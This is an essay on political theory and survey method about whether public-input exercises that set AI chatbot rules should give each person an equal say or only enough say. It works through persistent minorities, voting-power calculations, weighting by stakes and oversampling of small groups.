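# Equal Say or Enough Say: How to Count People When the Public Helps Set AI Values

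## Counting everyone equally and giving everyone enough say

Companies that build chatbots have to decide when the chatbots should refuse a request, how they should discuss politics and whose customs they should respect. Since about 2023, some of these companies, along with civic groups, have put such questions to members of the public and used the answers to write rules or train models. A public-input exercise is an organised process that asks people how AI systems should behave and combines their answers into one result. Its organisers have to decide how to count people. The familiar standard gives each person the same say, while a less familiar one requires only that each person have enough say and allows differences beyond that.

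Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to vote on 60 candidate rules for how a chatbot should handle religion, and adopts every rule that more than half of them support. Twenty of the 1,000 belong to a small religious community and vote the same way on everything. The majority votes against them on all 60 rules. Nobody cheated, and each of the 20 had one vote per rule, which counted as much as anyone else's. What, if anything, does the developer owe them?

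A rule needs 501 of the 1,000 votes to pass. If the 20 vote together, they change the result only when the other 980 people are almost evenly split, with between 481 and 500 of them supporting the rule. Giving each of the 20 a second vote would widen that range only to 471–510. A group that is outvoted on issue after issue, even though its members' votes count equally, is a persistent minority.

One might answer that the developer owes the group nothing more, because everyone had an equal vote and somebody has to lose. Another possible answer is that people whose input never came close to changing anything did not have enough say, whatever weight their votes carried. Both answers are vague until someone specifies what "say" covers and when in the exercise to measure it.

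### The stages of an exercise

Organisers begin by choosing whom to ask. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes a democratic process as having two inputs, a remit that sets out the decision to make and a constituent population. A representative subset, generally drawn by lot, then makes the decision. People the recruiters don't select have no say at any later stage. For example, the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) involved 1,002 US adults, and its screening questions removed anyone with no familiarity with generative AI.

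People's say also depends on the agenda. Huang and colleagues let participants write their own statements, but started them off with 21 examples and removed submissions that they judged irrelevant or offensive. For the survey behind *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI chose in advance the prompts that people would judge. A group has no say on its main concern if that concern never reaches the ballot. The agenda can also be much wider than a list of chatbot rules. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues point to earlier decisions on which the public might have a say, including whether to build a system for a given use at all, what data to collect and what objective to train for. Exercises on chatbot rules usually treat these decisions as settled.

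In some exercises, participants then discuss the questions. The organisers collect judgments, which can be votes, ratings, rankings or written reasons, and combine them into one result using a procedure called an aggregation rule. For the 1,000 voters, this rule is a simple majority.

Finally, someone has to turn the result into a document or training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But someone has to edit that list. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements by hand. OpenAI put proposed changes through internal review, adopted some of them, and acknowledged that it had not checked the final proposals with participants. So staff can still have a good deal of influence after participants have finished.

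### The same amount, or at least enough

In political theory, an egalitarian claim has the form "all Ps should have the same amount of X", where the Ps are the people concerned and X is what is being distributed. A sufficientarian claim has the form "all Ps should have at least F of X", where F is an absolute threshold, one that does not depend on what anybody else has. When X is "say", these become Political Equality (everyone should have an equal say) and Political Sufficiency (everyone should have enough of a say).

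In a third form, which is easy to confuse with sufficiency, all Ps should have at least H of X, where H depends on what others have, such as half the average. In everyday speech, "enough" can mean either F or H. To see the difference, suppose X is the number of candidate rules that a participant gets to vote on, F is 20, and H is half the average.

| How many rules people vote on | Same amount? | At least 20? | At least half the average? |
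|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 vote on 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 980 vote on 60, the group of 20 on 25 | No | Yes | No |
| All 1,000 vote on 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 980 vote on 30, the group of 20 on none | No | No | No |

In the second row, the group misses the relative threshold (about 29.7) only because everyone else votes on so many rules. If the other 980 people had voted on 30 rules each, the group's 25 would have cleared the threshold comfortably, though the group's own position would be the same. The third row should worry egalitarians because it shows that a developer can achieve perfect equality by giving everybody next to nothing. Outright exclusion fails every test in the table, so people can't tell which standard is right from their disgust at exclusion alone.

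F can be a bare minimum or a demanding level of participation, depending on what the say is supposed to be sufficient for. It can also differ between people. For example, a participant who reads the survey's language slowly may need twice as much time to have enough say.

"Everyone equally should have a vote" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody should be without a vote or that everybody should have the same number. All three claim forms include everybody, since each begins with "all Ps", but only the egalitarian form adds that the amounts must match. Descriptions of real exercises do not always make clear which kind of equality is meant. Huang and colleagues write that every participant had "an equal ability to express their views and vote". This is equality of opportunity, which is compatible with some people writing many statements and others none. Ovadya and colleagues adopt a definition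 of democracy that requires "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage" of the decision. Giving each person one vote would presumably satisfy this definition, even if participants had very different chances to shape the ballot.

### What the threshold does

Sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is that everyone has enough of a good, is usually a combination of theses. In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Timmer (2021) credits these theses to the philosophers Paula Casal and Liam Shields.

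The positive thesis is that it matters morally that people reach the threshold. The negative thesis is that once they have reached it, no further distributive criteria apply, so inequality above the threshold does not matter. Harry Frankfurt held a view of this sort about money, writing that if everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had ...". The more cautious shift thesis is that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough, so inequality above the threshold could still matter in a different way or to a lesser degree. As Timmer notes, the negative thesis is a specific version of the shift thesis, in which no distributive reasons remain above the threshold.

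Suppose everyone in the example votes on at least 20 rules, but a hundred enthusiasts vote on all 60. The positive thesis doesn't cover this difference. Someone who accepts the negative thesis will say nobody has a complaint. Someone who accepts only the shift thesis might still object that the enthusiasts will effectively decide the rules few others reached, but would consider this less urgent than the complaint of a participant who got to vote on only three.

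Egalitarians can accept the positive thesis. They can require equal amounts and also require that the equal amount be at least F, which rules out the third row of the table. But they have to reject the negative thesis, so the dispute between the two camps is mostly about what happens above F.

Timmer distinguishes absolute priority, under which any benefit to people below the threshold outweighs any benefit to people above it, regardless of the size of the benefits or the number of people, from weighted priority, under which large enough benefits to others can outweigh benefits to those below. Suppose three participants need a translation to have enough say, and paying for it would cut the discussion time of the other 997, who would still have enough. Under absolute priority, the three should get the translation. Under weighted priority, the decision depends on how much they would gain and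 how much the others would lose.

Timmer also points out that helping people below the threshold can conflict with lifting people over it. Suppose the organisers can offer ten more votes in total, ten participants have voted on 19 rules each, and one has voted on 5. They can bring the ten up to the threshold of 20, or bring the worst-off person from 5 to 15, which leaves all eleven below it. Timmer thinks sufficientarians should care about both aims and state which comes first. A developer who reports only the percentage of participants who reach the threshold has already put lifting people over it first.

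### Voice, influence and satisfaction

So far X has been a number of votes, which is easy to count but is probably not what the 20 would complain about. A threshold could apply to at least three other things: voice, which is the opportunity to express a view and have it considered; influence, which is how much a person's input can change the result; and satisfaction, which is how acceptable the person finds the result.

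Voice, influence and satisfaction with the rules don't always go together. If the organisers read its comments with care, the group of 20 may have had plenty of voice but still had practically no influence on any of the 60 votes. Somebody who ignored the invitation had neither voice nor influence, yet may be delighted with the rules because the majority happens to share their opinions.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, offer a case of equal turns without equal influence. They had AI agents represent simulated people in discussions about how to divide a safety budget among four priorities. Each agent sent one message per round. Even so, the final budget ended up closer to the wishes of people whose agents had instructions to write at length or to be less cooperative, and closer to the wishes of those whose agents spoke later.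 If $p_i$ is the percentage that a person wants for priority $i$, and $g_i$ is what the group gives it, the measure of influence was

$$100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|.$$

A person who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 25 each scores 80. A person who wanted the even split scores 100, perhaps without having influenced anyone. The formula therefore measures how close the result is to a person's preference. Because Anthis and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, the differences in average scores are still good evidence that those instructions shifted the outcome. But an individual's score reflects both influence and the luck of already agreeing with the group, so a developer who set a minimum score to guarantee "influence" would be guaranteeing something closer to satisfaction.

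Asking people directly whether they felt heard has its own difficulties. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system anonymously relayed the dissenting opinions of junior group members. The juniors reported much less influence and much less satisfaction with the process, but their satisfaction with the outcome fell only slightly, so a survey needs separate questions about process and outcome. Some people also infer that they were heard from getting the result they wanted. A participant quoted in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) said, "When it went my way... they must have listened." Another was pleased that "my vote counted just as much as everyone else", which is a judgment about equal weight. These two remarks don't show how common either attitude is, but they are a reason not to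 treat answers to "did you feel heard?" as a measure of voice alone.

The exercise as a whole may also have very little influence. Ovadya and colleagues rank processes by how much power the organisation hands over. At their level 1, the public's output informs a developer, who can interpret it at will. At level 2, it takes effect by default unless the developer uses a predetermined procedure to amend or veto it, and from level 3 it is binding within its remit. A thousand people with equal votes at level 1 may therefore have no influence at all. *Lost in Translation* (2025) uses a similar scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). At its lowest level, organisers only give people balanced information. At a higher level, though not the highest, they promise that people's concerns will be "directly reflected in the alternatives developed". Participants can have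 equal influence anywhere on these scales, but an absolute threshold for influence is harder to meet near the bottom because it depends on what the developer does with the answers.

### Mixing the standards

An exercise can treat people equally at some stages and set a floor (a guaranteed minimum) at others. The developer in the example could draw the 1,000 people by a lottery in which every adult has the same chance, and give each participant one vote per rule. For the agenda and the discussion, it could guarantee everyone the chance to propose one rule and five minutes to speak, while letting some propose ten rules or speak for fifteen minutes.

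Real exercises contain similar mixtures, though not always for reasons of principle. OpenAI had each participant review between 5 and 20 prompts, so some people could supply four times as many rankings as others. This set both a floor and a cap. The cap has a counterpart in philosophy, where *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers whether sufficientarians should also accept upper limits. Huang and colleagues required participants to cast 30 votes, or to vote on everything available if there was less, before adding statements of their own. The stated purpose was to reduce duplicates and nonsense. For participants, the rule worked as an entry requirement for setting the agenda, although it looks like a floor under voting.

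A process that meets a standard at one stage may still fail it at the next. Equal votes left the group of 20 with almost no influence, and an equal chance to speak will not help someone whose topic the organisers have already removed. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the weight of different groups' preferences may need to change from one stage of development to another. They want a democratic body to set those weights so that developers cannot use technical arguments to override the public. This body could be a deliberative council with expert advisers, though the council would also have to decide how to count its own members.

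## Whether people are owed an equal say or enough of one

Organisers who hold a vote usually give everyone one vote, and the usual justification is Political Equality. Bengtson and Nielsen (2026) argue in *Having enough of a say* that Political Sufficiency supports one person, one vote just as well and is the better principle. The difference matters to the 20 people who lost all 60 votes on the chatbot's rules, because they had equal votes but perhaps not enough say.

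### From exclusion to one person, one vote

Bengtson and Nielsen begin with injustices that people often cite in favour of political equality, such as a country that denies the vote to women or to Black people. Outright exclusion violates both the principle that people are owed an equal say and the principle that they are owed enough say. A sufficientarian can therefore condemn it without knowing exactly how much say is enough.

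Getting from "enough" to exactly one vote each is harder, because enough often doesn't mean equal. Someone can enjoy good health even if her neighbour's is better. Bengtson and Nielsen answer that political influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. A master's degree is worth a lot in a job market where everyone else has a bachelor's degree and much less where everyone else has a doctorate. Similarly, a person with the only vote in a country is its dictator, while a person with one vote in a country where everyone else has two has less say than anyone else.

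Bengtson and Nielsen distinguish a shortage of say from ordinary scarcity. When two people divide a cake, a bigger slice for one means a smaller slice for the other, but a bigger cake would solve the problem. If they vote on how to cut it and A has most of the votes, A decides, and it makes little difference whether B has 49% of the votes or 1%. Adding more votes wouldn't help B if A kept the majority. Bengtson and Nielsen conclude that an unequal say necessarily leaves somebody with an insufficient say. They also think that a surplus of something else, such as well-being, can't make up for a shortfall in say. On this view, a developer couldn't compensate participants it had ignored by giving them a free subscription.

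### One extra vote among five million

An obvious objection to deriving one person, one vote from sufficiency is that a tiny inequality seems harmless. In a case that Bengtson and Nielsen call Random Democracy, everyone has one vote except a randomly chosen citizen, Random, who has two. Suppose there are five million voters. If the other 4,999,999 had enough say before, they surely still do. So it seems that only an egalitarian can object to the extra vote, and that sufficiency doesn't quite lead to one person, one vote.

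They first consider a version in which the extra vote goes to Little, the only member of a persistent minority. They suspect that Little still lacks enough say, because Little would be outvoted as reliably with two votes as with one. The same is true of the 20, whose second votes would barely have changed the range of results in which they mattered.

For Random, they offer the Conditional Argument, which covers three common reasons for wanting an equal say: people need to protect their interests, to govern themselves and to relate to one another as equals. If Random's extra vote is too small to give him a meaningfully better chance of protecting his interests, egalitarians who care about protecting interests have no complaint. If it is big enough to do so, then, because votes are positional, it also leaves everyone else with too little chance of protecting theirs. They argue similarly for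 the other two reasons and conclude that *if* equality justifies one person, one vote, so does sufficiency. This leaves open whether either of them does.

The second half of this dilemma is the weak part. A person can have a complaint that Random has twice her influence, even if her own has hardly changed. Bengtson and Nielsen can turn this into a complaint about insufficiency only if Random's gain causes her a real loss. The size of that loss can be calculated.

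A standard measure of voting power is the chance of casting the deciding vote if every voter tosses a fair coin. With $n = 2m+1$ voters who have one vote each, a voter decides the result when the other $2m$ split evenly, which has probability

$$p = \binom{2m}{m}\frac{1}{2^{2m}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

For 1,001 voters this is about 0.025, or one in 40. For five million it is about 0.00036, or one in 2,800.

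If 1,000 people share the 1,001 votes, so that one person has two, that person's power is 0.0504. Everyone else's is 0.02520, about 0.1% less than the 0.02523 each person had when 1,001 people had one vote each. With five million people, the fall is about one part in five million. Random's extra vote could push the others below a threshold of influence only if the threshold lay within that gap, and it's hard to think of a reason for putting it there. On this measure, an egalitarian can object to Random Democracy, but a sufficientarian almost certainly can't.

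The loss grows if more people get a second vote. When person $i$ has $w_i$ votes, and no one person's votes dominate, voting power is usually close to $w_i\sqrt{2/(\pi\sum_j w_j^2)}$. For 1,000 people, this gives:

| People with a second vote | Voting power of a person with one vote | Fall from equal voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | – |
| 10 | 0.0249 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.0221 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.0160 | 37% |

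So influence is positional in the sense that giving some people extra votes reduces everyone else's influence. Whether this leaves anyone with too little depends on how many people get extra votes and on how much say is enough. If aristocrats each had a second vote, a large aristocracy could leave everybody else with too little say, but a handful of aristocrats would still lose most votes on which the rest of the country disagreed with them. The claim that unequal say *necessarily* means too little say for some people is therefore too strong.

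Bengtson and Nielsen's cake example makes the view that people are owed enough say look more plausible than it is because only two people are involved. If three people have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a proposal needs 51 to pass, the first person can pass it with either of the others, who can't pass it together. The first person's vote decides the result in three of the four ways the other two can vote, while each of the others decides it in only one of four. The person with 49 votes therefore has the same power as the person with one. An organiser who guaranteed everyone at least ten votes would think that the second person had enough and the third did not, so a threshold for influence can't just be a number of votes.

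It also can't just be a number from the coin-toss formula. If the 980 other voters in the chatbot example tossed coins, the group of 20, voting together, would decide the outcome about 48% of the time. If each of the 980 instead had a 45% chance of supporting a rule that the group wanted, the group would decide the outcome only about 0.6% of the time. The formula describes a voting rule without using any information about people's opinions, so it misses the problem of a persistent minority, which is already known to be outnumbered.

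### Equality without a floor

Bengtson and Nielsen then argue that sufficiency is the better principle. In one example, they compare None, where nobody has a vote, with All, where everybody has one. People have an equal say in both cases, so Political Equality gives no reason to prefer All. A sufficientarian prefers All because nobody has enough say in None.

This is a version of the levelling-down objection, which says that egalitarians have to welcome, at least in one respect, a change that takes from some and gives to nobody. Egalitarians can answer that they care both that people have a say and that they have the same amount of it, a view Bengtson and Nielsen call Positive Political Equality. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that the first half of this view is about absolute amounts, which looks like an idea borrowed from sufficientarians. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute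 about inequality above the threshold.

A system can also guarantee everyone a minimum say without giving everyone an equal one. John Stuart Mill proposed that everyone should have at least one vote and that people with better judgment should have more. In *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, Estlund argues that John Rawls's theory of justice could allow this. Rawls presumed that votes should be equal, but he would have allowed an exception if the people with fewer votes could accept it because it better protected their other liberties. Estlund adds that there may be good reasons never to try it, including the risk that people would abuse the idea.

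In an earlier essay he had objected to political equality with the example of a debate in which the two sides can have either 50 and 60 minutes or 2 minutes each. It would be silly to insist on 2 minutes each, since nobody could explain anything complicated in that time. But if they could have 40 minutes each, many people would prefer that to 50 and 60, even though the debate would be slightly less thorough. Two minutes each is wrong because it is too little, so the example doesn't count against equality at a decent level.

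Egalitarians can therefore distinguish two kinds of levelling down. The strong kind makes people equal below the level at which they have enough, and the weak kind makes them equal at or above it. An egalitarian can accept the weak kind and reject the strong kind, but only if she says where the level is. People often object to sufficientarianism on the grounds that nobody can agree on a threshold. Egalitarians who want to avoid strong levelling down have the same problem. (Thresholds for satisfaction with the result raise further difficulties, which come up with the methods for combining answers.)

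Bengtson and Nielsen next try to isolate inequality with another pair of cases. In Random+, which is Random Democracy renamed, everyone has one vote except Random, who has two. In Random−, everyone has two votes except Random, who has one. They argue that the two cases are comparably unequal for an egalitarian, but they find Random− intuitively worse. They think this is because Random may well have too little say in Random−, while it is much less clear that anybody does in Random+.

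An egalitarian might reply that we should count how many people have more than the worst off. In Random+ that is one person and in Random− it is everyone else, so Random− is worse. Bengtson and Nielsen answer with Dictator, in which one person has a vote and nobody else does. Again only one person has more than the worst off, so this egalitarian would have to say that Dictator is no worse than Random+. But she could also consider how large the gap is. In Random+, Random has twice as many votes as anyone else, whereas a dictator has infinitely many times as many. So the example is a problem for one way of measuring inequality, but probably not for all of them.

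The intuition that Random− is objectionable probably has more to do with the insult of being singled out than with influence. Suppose there are five million people, and Random has one vote while the other 4,999,999 have two each. Because that is an odd number of people, one side always leads by at least two votes, and Random's vote can never change the result. If one more citizen with two votes joins, the others can tie exactly, in which case Random decides. His voting power is then the same as everyone else's, yet few people would think that Random− has stopped being objectionable.

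A case called Expanding Democracy challenges the sufficiency view's use of an absolute threshold. Everyone has one vote, and the population keeps growing. Eventually each vote has so little effect that perhaps nobody has enough say, although everyone's say is still equal. If the threshold were a 1-in-1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, people would fall below it once there were about 640,000 voters. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that if nobody has enough say, the situation is bad in the same way as None, and that there may be reasonable limits to how large a self-governing group should be. If only some people have too little say, influence is also unequal, so egalitarians should object too.

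The reply has an awkward consequence for public-input exercises, because a small exercise gives participants more influence than a full ballot would but gives members of the public less. Suppose that a developer could ask all five million people in a country or draw 1,001 of them by lot. Each of the 1,001 would have about 70 times as much voting power as a voter in the full ballot. But before the draw, a citizen's chance of being selected and then casting the deciding vote is about one in 200,000, compared with one in 2,800 if everyone votes. A developer who claims that people had enough influence therefore has to specify whether this means the participants or all members of the public.

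Finally, Bengtson and Nielsen argue that sufficiency needs fewer controversial assumptions. Nobody thinks everyone must have the same amount of food, so egalitarians have to explain why votes are different. If they answer that votes are positional, their real concern seems to be how much influence people end up with. In *Sufficiency on Political Inequality*, published on Justice Everywhere, Nielsen argues more generally that inequality is objectionable only when it comes with some deficiency, such as poverty or discrimination. He sees no such deficiency in the gap in development between Denmark and slightly better-off Norway. In a comment, Pierre-Etienne Vandamme doubted that the two camps would ever agree, because some people have a strong intuition that equality matters in itself, even if they can't say where that intuition comes from.

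### Why an equal say might matter anyway

Christiano (2011), an egalitarian, bases the case for an equal say in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* on the fact that people disagree about justice. Whatever law a society passes, some of its members will think it treats them unfairly. If everyone had an equal say, they can still see that the procedure treated them as equals. Christiano's principle of public equality is that a society should treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves. The principle also requires liberal rights and an economic minimum, so even this egalitarian view includes a floor.

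Public equality is a better answer to Random Democracy than an appeal to influence. Everyone can see that the state has treated Random differently by giving him an extra vote, without having to calculate the vote's effect. Bengtson and Nielsen list public equality among the theories they lack the space to discuss in depth. They could reply that visible inequality leaves people with too little social status, which they suspect is positional too. But if one stranger's extra vote pushes five million people below the threshold for status, it's hard to see how that threshold differs from a demand for equality.

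Participants in a public-input exercise can also check equal say more easily than enough say. They can easily verify that everyone had one vote, but to judge whether everyone had enough say, they would have to know the threshold, who chose it and why. Experiments have begun to test whether participants find equal votes fairer.

Still, some of the appeal of equality comes from examples in which people have both less say than others and less than enough. In an earlier essay, Christiano argued that people can legitimately infer that society treats their moral standing as lower if their judgment "is not permitted a hearing". He concluded that justice demands equal respect for each person's judgment. But someone who gets no hearing has both problems, so we can't tell from this example whether a person who gets 15 minutes while others get 20 has the same complaint. Christiano could repair the argument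 by starting from people who get a lesser hearing rather than none.

His claims about self-respect are harder to repair. People plausibly lose self-respect when everyone ignores them, but it is much less plausible that they lose much of it whenever someone else has slightly more influence. Voters in countries with first-past-the-post elections often have unequal influence, and many who know this seem to lose little self-respect over it. An egalitarian who thinks such inequalities are unjust anyway would do better to say that they are wrong whether or not they hurt anyone.

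The opposite confusion is also possible. The political theorist Mark Warren held that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to influence it, but he defined corruption as a kind of exclusion. Suppose the organiser of the chatbot exercise takes a bribe to count the votes of one company's employees twice. This is corrupt even though nobody is excluded and the other participants may still have plenty of say. A sufficientarian can object to the bribe and the deception, but an egalitarian can object directly to the extra votes.

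In famous cases of disenfranchisement, the people excluded had both less say than others and too little say. An unequal process in which everyone has enough say is a better test of the egalitarian view, and people's intuitions about such a process tend to be weaker.

Another egalitarian argument concerns relationships. Viehoff (2019) sets it out in *Power and Equality*: certain relationships between equals are valuable for their own sake; roughly equal power is an essential part of them; a political community should be a relationship of this kind; so its members should have equal power. Niko Kolodny, who helped develop this approach, worries about societies in which some people stand above others, as the lord of a manor stands above his servant.

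Viehoff is sympathetic to the argument but thinks it draws on two different models. The first, a society without castes, clearly applies to large groups of strangers, but it requires only that any inequality of power be justified in a way that is compatible with everyone's being morally equal. An elected mayor, for example, has more power than her neighbours but doesn't belong to a higher caste. The second model, friendship, does require equal power. If one friend always chooses where to go on holiday because she claims to have better taste, something has gone wrong with the friendship. But it is doubtful whether a country is enough like a friendship for the same standard to apply.

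A thousand people who fill in a survey and never meet don't have anything like a friendship, so on Viehoff's analysis this argument probably wouldn't give them a claim to equal power. A panel that meets over several weekends to draft rules together is more like a friendship, and its members might reasonably resent a colleague with two votes.

Viehoff also distinguishes treating equality as a baseline from treating it as an ideal. If equality is a baseline, people need a good reason to depart from it, but once they have one, there is nothing to regret. If it is an ideal, a good reason can outweigh it, but something of value is still lost. Suppose the developer gives extra votes on religious questions to the group of 20. People who hold either view will ask whether the reason is good enough, but only those who see equality as an ideal will also ask whether the developer could have protected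 the group without unequal votes.

### Say in proportion to stakes

One reason to give the 20 people extra votes is that the chatbot's treatment of their religion matters more to them than to the other 980. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue more generally, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They use "stakes" to mean how much the decision affects a person's interests, so feeling strongly about it isn't enough.

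On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in most national elections. People with no stake get no vote, so local people make local decisions, and only the individual has a say over her own thoughts. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see this as an advantage over equality, since nobody believes that all the world's citizens should vote on a village's bus routes. Against Christiano, they argue that equal power doesn't give equal consideration to people's interests when their stakes differ, because many people with small stakes can outvote a few with large ones.

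Christiano partly agrees. He thinks equal say is particularly suitable where people have equal stakes, and that people in modern states often do, because so many of their fundamental interests depend on shared laws, courts and schools. The dispute is then about whether people's stakes in a given decision are as equal as they are in a national election, and for sixty rules about religion they probably aren't.

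Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a simple theorem about weighted majority voting. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves the interests of person $i$, and let $f$ be a concave function, which gives more importance to gains for people who are badly off. When people choose between $x$ and $y$, person $i$'s vote has weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|.$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the option with the higher total of $f(I_i)$ wins, because the weights on each side add up to that side's total gain.

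Suppose seven people would be at level 100 under rule A and 81 under rule B, while two would be at 4 under A and 36 under B. Let $f$ be the square root. Each of the seven has a weight of $10 - 9 = 1$, and each of the two has a weight of $6 - 2 = 4$. B wins by 8 to 7, although seven of the nine people prefer A. Without the square root, A would win by $7 \times 19 = 133$ to $2 \times 32 = 64$. The result depends on how much priority the organisers give to the worse off, as well as on how they measure interests.

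Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that organisers can have a rough idea of how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which side she is on, so they still need a vote. This is often true of religion. A developer could guess that rules about a small faith matter a lot to its members and still not know which rules they want.

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) reach a related result in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, a paper in computational social choice, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Votes can show which option a person prefers without showing how strongly. If 501 people slightly prefer one rule and 499 would suffer badly under it, the rule wins, and there is no limit to how much worse it can be than the alternative. The paper measures this by distortion, or how bad the winner can be for overall welfare because that information is missing. It argues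 that we can reasonably assume some knowledge of stakes, and derives limits on distortion when voters' weights reflect those stakes.

Someone still has to measure the stakes separately for each pair of options, because a person might care deeply whether A or B is chosen but be almost indifferent between B and C. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that stakes should come from a theory of justice, but participants may disagree about that theory as much as they do about chatbots. A developer that chooses the theory gains considerable control over the outcome. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also think that votes can have different weights, but they argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections and defend their own, which they base on personal autonomy.

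Weights also don't always match power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention a voter with one vote who can never change the result because the three other voters have two votes each. This case is Random− with four people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey still prefer proportional weights, because their theorem is about weights and the difference from voting power is small in large electorates.

Proportional say doesn't guarantee enough say. If each of the 20 has a weight of 40 and each of the other 980 voters has a weight of 1, the 20 have 800 votes and still lose whenever everyone else opposes them. At a weight of 50, they would win every time. A sufficientarian might think that a weight of 40 gives the 20 too little influence and a weight of 50 leaves the others with too little. Proportionality can also leave someone with a small stake almost without a voice. This is a problem if the threshold for enough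 say is the same for everybody, but less of one if the threshold depends on what is at stake for each person, as sufficientarians can accept.

### When the input is only advice

The case for moving from enough say to equal say depends on influence being positional, and the voting-power calculations assume that a vote decides the outcome. But public input on AI is often only advice, which a developer may use as it likes. The argument below about how advice works is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

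Suppose one participant points out that a chatbot's tips on religious fasting could be dangerous for people with diabetes. If other participants then write 300 comments about jokes, the developer's staff still know about the danger and have the same reason to address it. A vote against a rule cancels a vote for it, but raising one consideration doesn't cancel another, so some people can raise far more of them than others without leaving anyone with too little say.

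Persuasion is similar. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't count changing people's minds with good reasons as unequal power, because those people then act on their own judgment, but they do count charisma, manipulation and threats. So if the participant with the point about diabetes convinces half the room, she has had more influence than most but hasn't taken power from anyone.

But advice can easily become rival. Staff who receive 50,000 comments won't read them all carefully, and one person's long comment may take up time they would have spent on another's. Staff may also count how many comments mention each topic, which makes the comments something like votes. In the simulated budget discussions by Anthis and colleagues, agents that wrote more moved the result towards their own side, and money spent on one priority wasn't available for another. At some point a developer also has to decide whether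 its chatbot may joke about religion. The developer can't adopt both answers, although it could add a rule about fasting without dropping any other rule.

A rough test for any stage of an exercise is whether a person's input would have counted for more if other people had contributed less. If so, as in a vote on a single final rule, large inequalities can leave people with too little say, and even someone who thinks people are owed only enough say has a reason to keep shares fairly equal. If not, the organisers' first duty is to make sure somebody with the power to change the rules reads and considers what each person wrote.

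## Who is asked and how their answers are weighted

Only 1,000 people in the country voted on the chatbot's rules, with one vote each, although the developer presumably wanted rules that reflect what the public thinks. Whether all members of the public counted equally depends on how the developer found its 1,000 respondents and how much weight it gave each answer.

### Equal respondents and equal members of the public

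Suppose the country has 50 million adults, and a million of them, or 2%, belong to the small religious community. If the developer draws 1,000 adults at random, each adult has a 1 in 50,000 chance of taking part, and one vote per respondent gives every adult the same expected weight. More generally, let $\pi_i$ be person $i$'s chance of taking part and $w_i$ the weight of their answer if they do. People count equally when $\pi_i w_i$ is the same for everyone, so survey statisticians make each weight proportional to $1/\pi_i$.

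Giving each respondent one vote does not give each member of the public an equal say when some people are more likely than others to take part. Suppose the community makes up 2% of the public, and the developer recruits 100 of its members and 900 other people. A rule is supported by 90% of the community and 48% of everyone else. With one vote per respondent, support is $0.10 \times 90 + 0.90 \times 48 = 52.2\%$ and the rule passes. Among the public, support is $0.02 \times 90 + 0.98 \times 48 = 48.8\%$ and it should fail.

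To get the second figure from the same 1,000 people, the developer gives each of the 100 a weight of $20/100 = 0.2$ and each of the others a weight of $980/900 \approx 1.09$. The 100 then have 20 votes between them, as they would in a proportional sample. Each of them counts less than a fifth as much as any other respondent *because* the developer wants all members of the public to count equally.

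This could be awkward to explain to the 100, since a fifth of a vote isn't the visibly equal treatment that Christiano asks for. The developer could instead choose about 18 of the 100 by lot, give them one full vote each alongside the 900, and use the answers of all 100 only to report what the community thinks.

### Enough respondents to know what a group thinks

The reason to recruit 100 is that 20 people are too few to show what a million think. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* explains that pollsters often recruit more members of a small group than its population share would give them, and then correct the totals by weighting. The 95% margin of error for a percentage $p$ from $n$ randomly chosen people is about

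$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is largest when opinion is evenly split. For 20 people it is then 22 percentage points, and for 100 it is 10.

Oversampling makes the overall result slightly less precise. The usual measure of the loss is Kish's effective sample size, which the blog Healthcare Economist describes as the approximate size of an equal-probability sample that would be as precise as the weighted one:

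$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 100 weights of 0.2 and 900 of about 1.09, this gives $1{,}000^2/1{,}071 \approx 934$. The developer has paid for 1,000 interviews but gets the precision of 934. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of community members in a sample of 1,000.

| Community members recruited | Margin for the community | Effective sample size | Margin for the whole public |
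|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21.9 | 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 50 | ±13.9 | 981 | ±3.1 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | 934 | ±3.2 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | 832 | ±3.4 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | 520 | ±4.3 |

Adding the first 80 extra members therefore reduces the precision of the overall results very little. The formula assumes that opinions vary about as much inside the community as outside it. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kalton, Brick and Lê warn survey designers to check this assumption.

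A margin of error of about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 respondents, whether the community has one million members or ten million. A minimum sample for each subgroup is therefore an absolute threshold, the kind sufficientarians have in mind. An organiser can set this minimum and still give each person equal weight in the total, so at this stage they don't have to choose between equal say and enough say.

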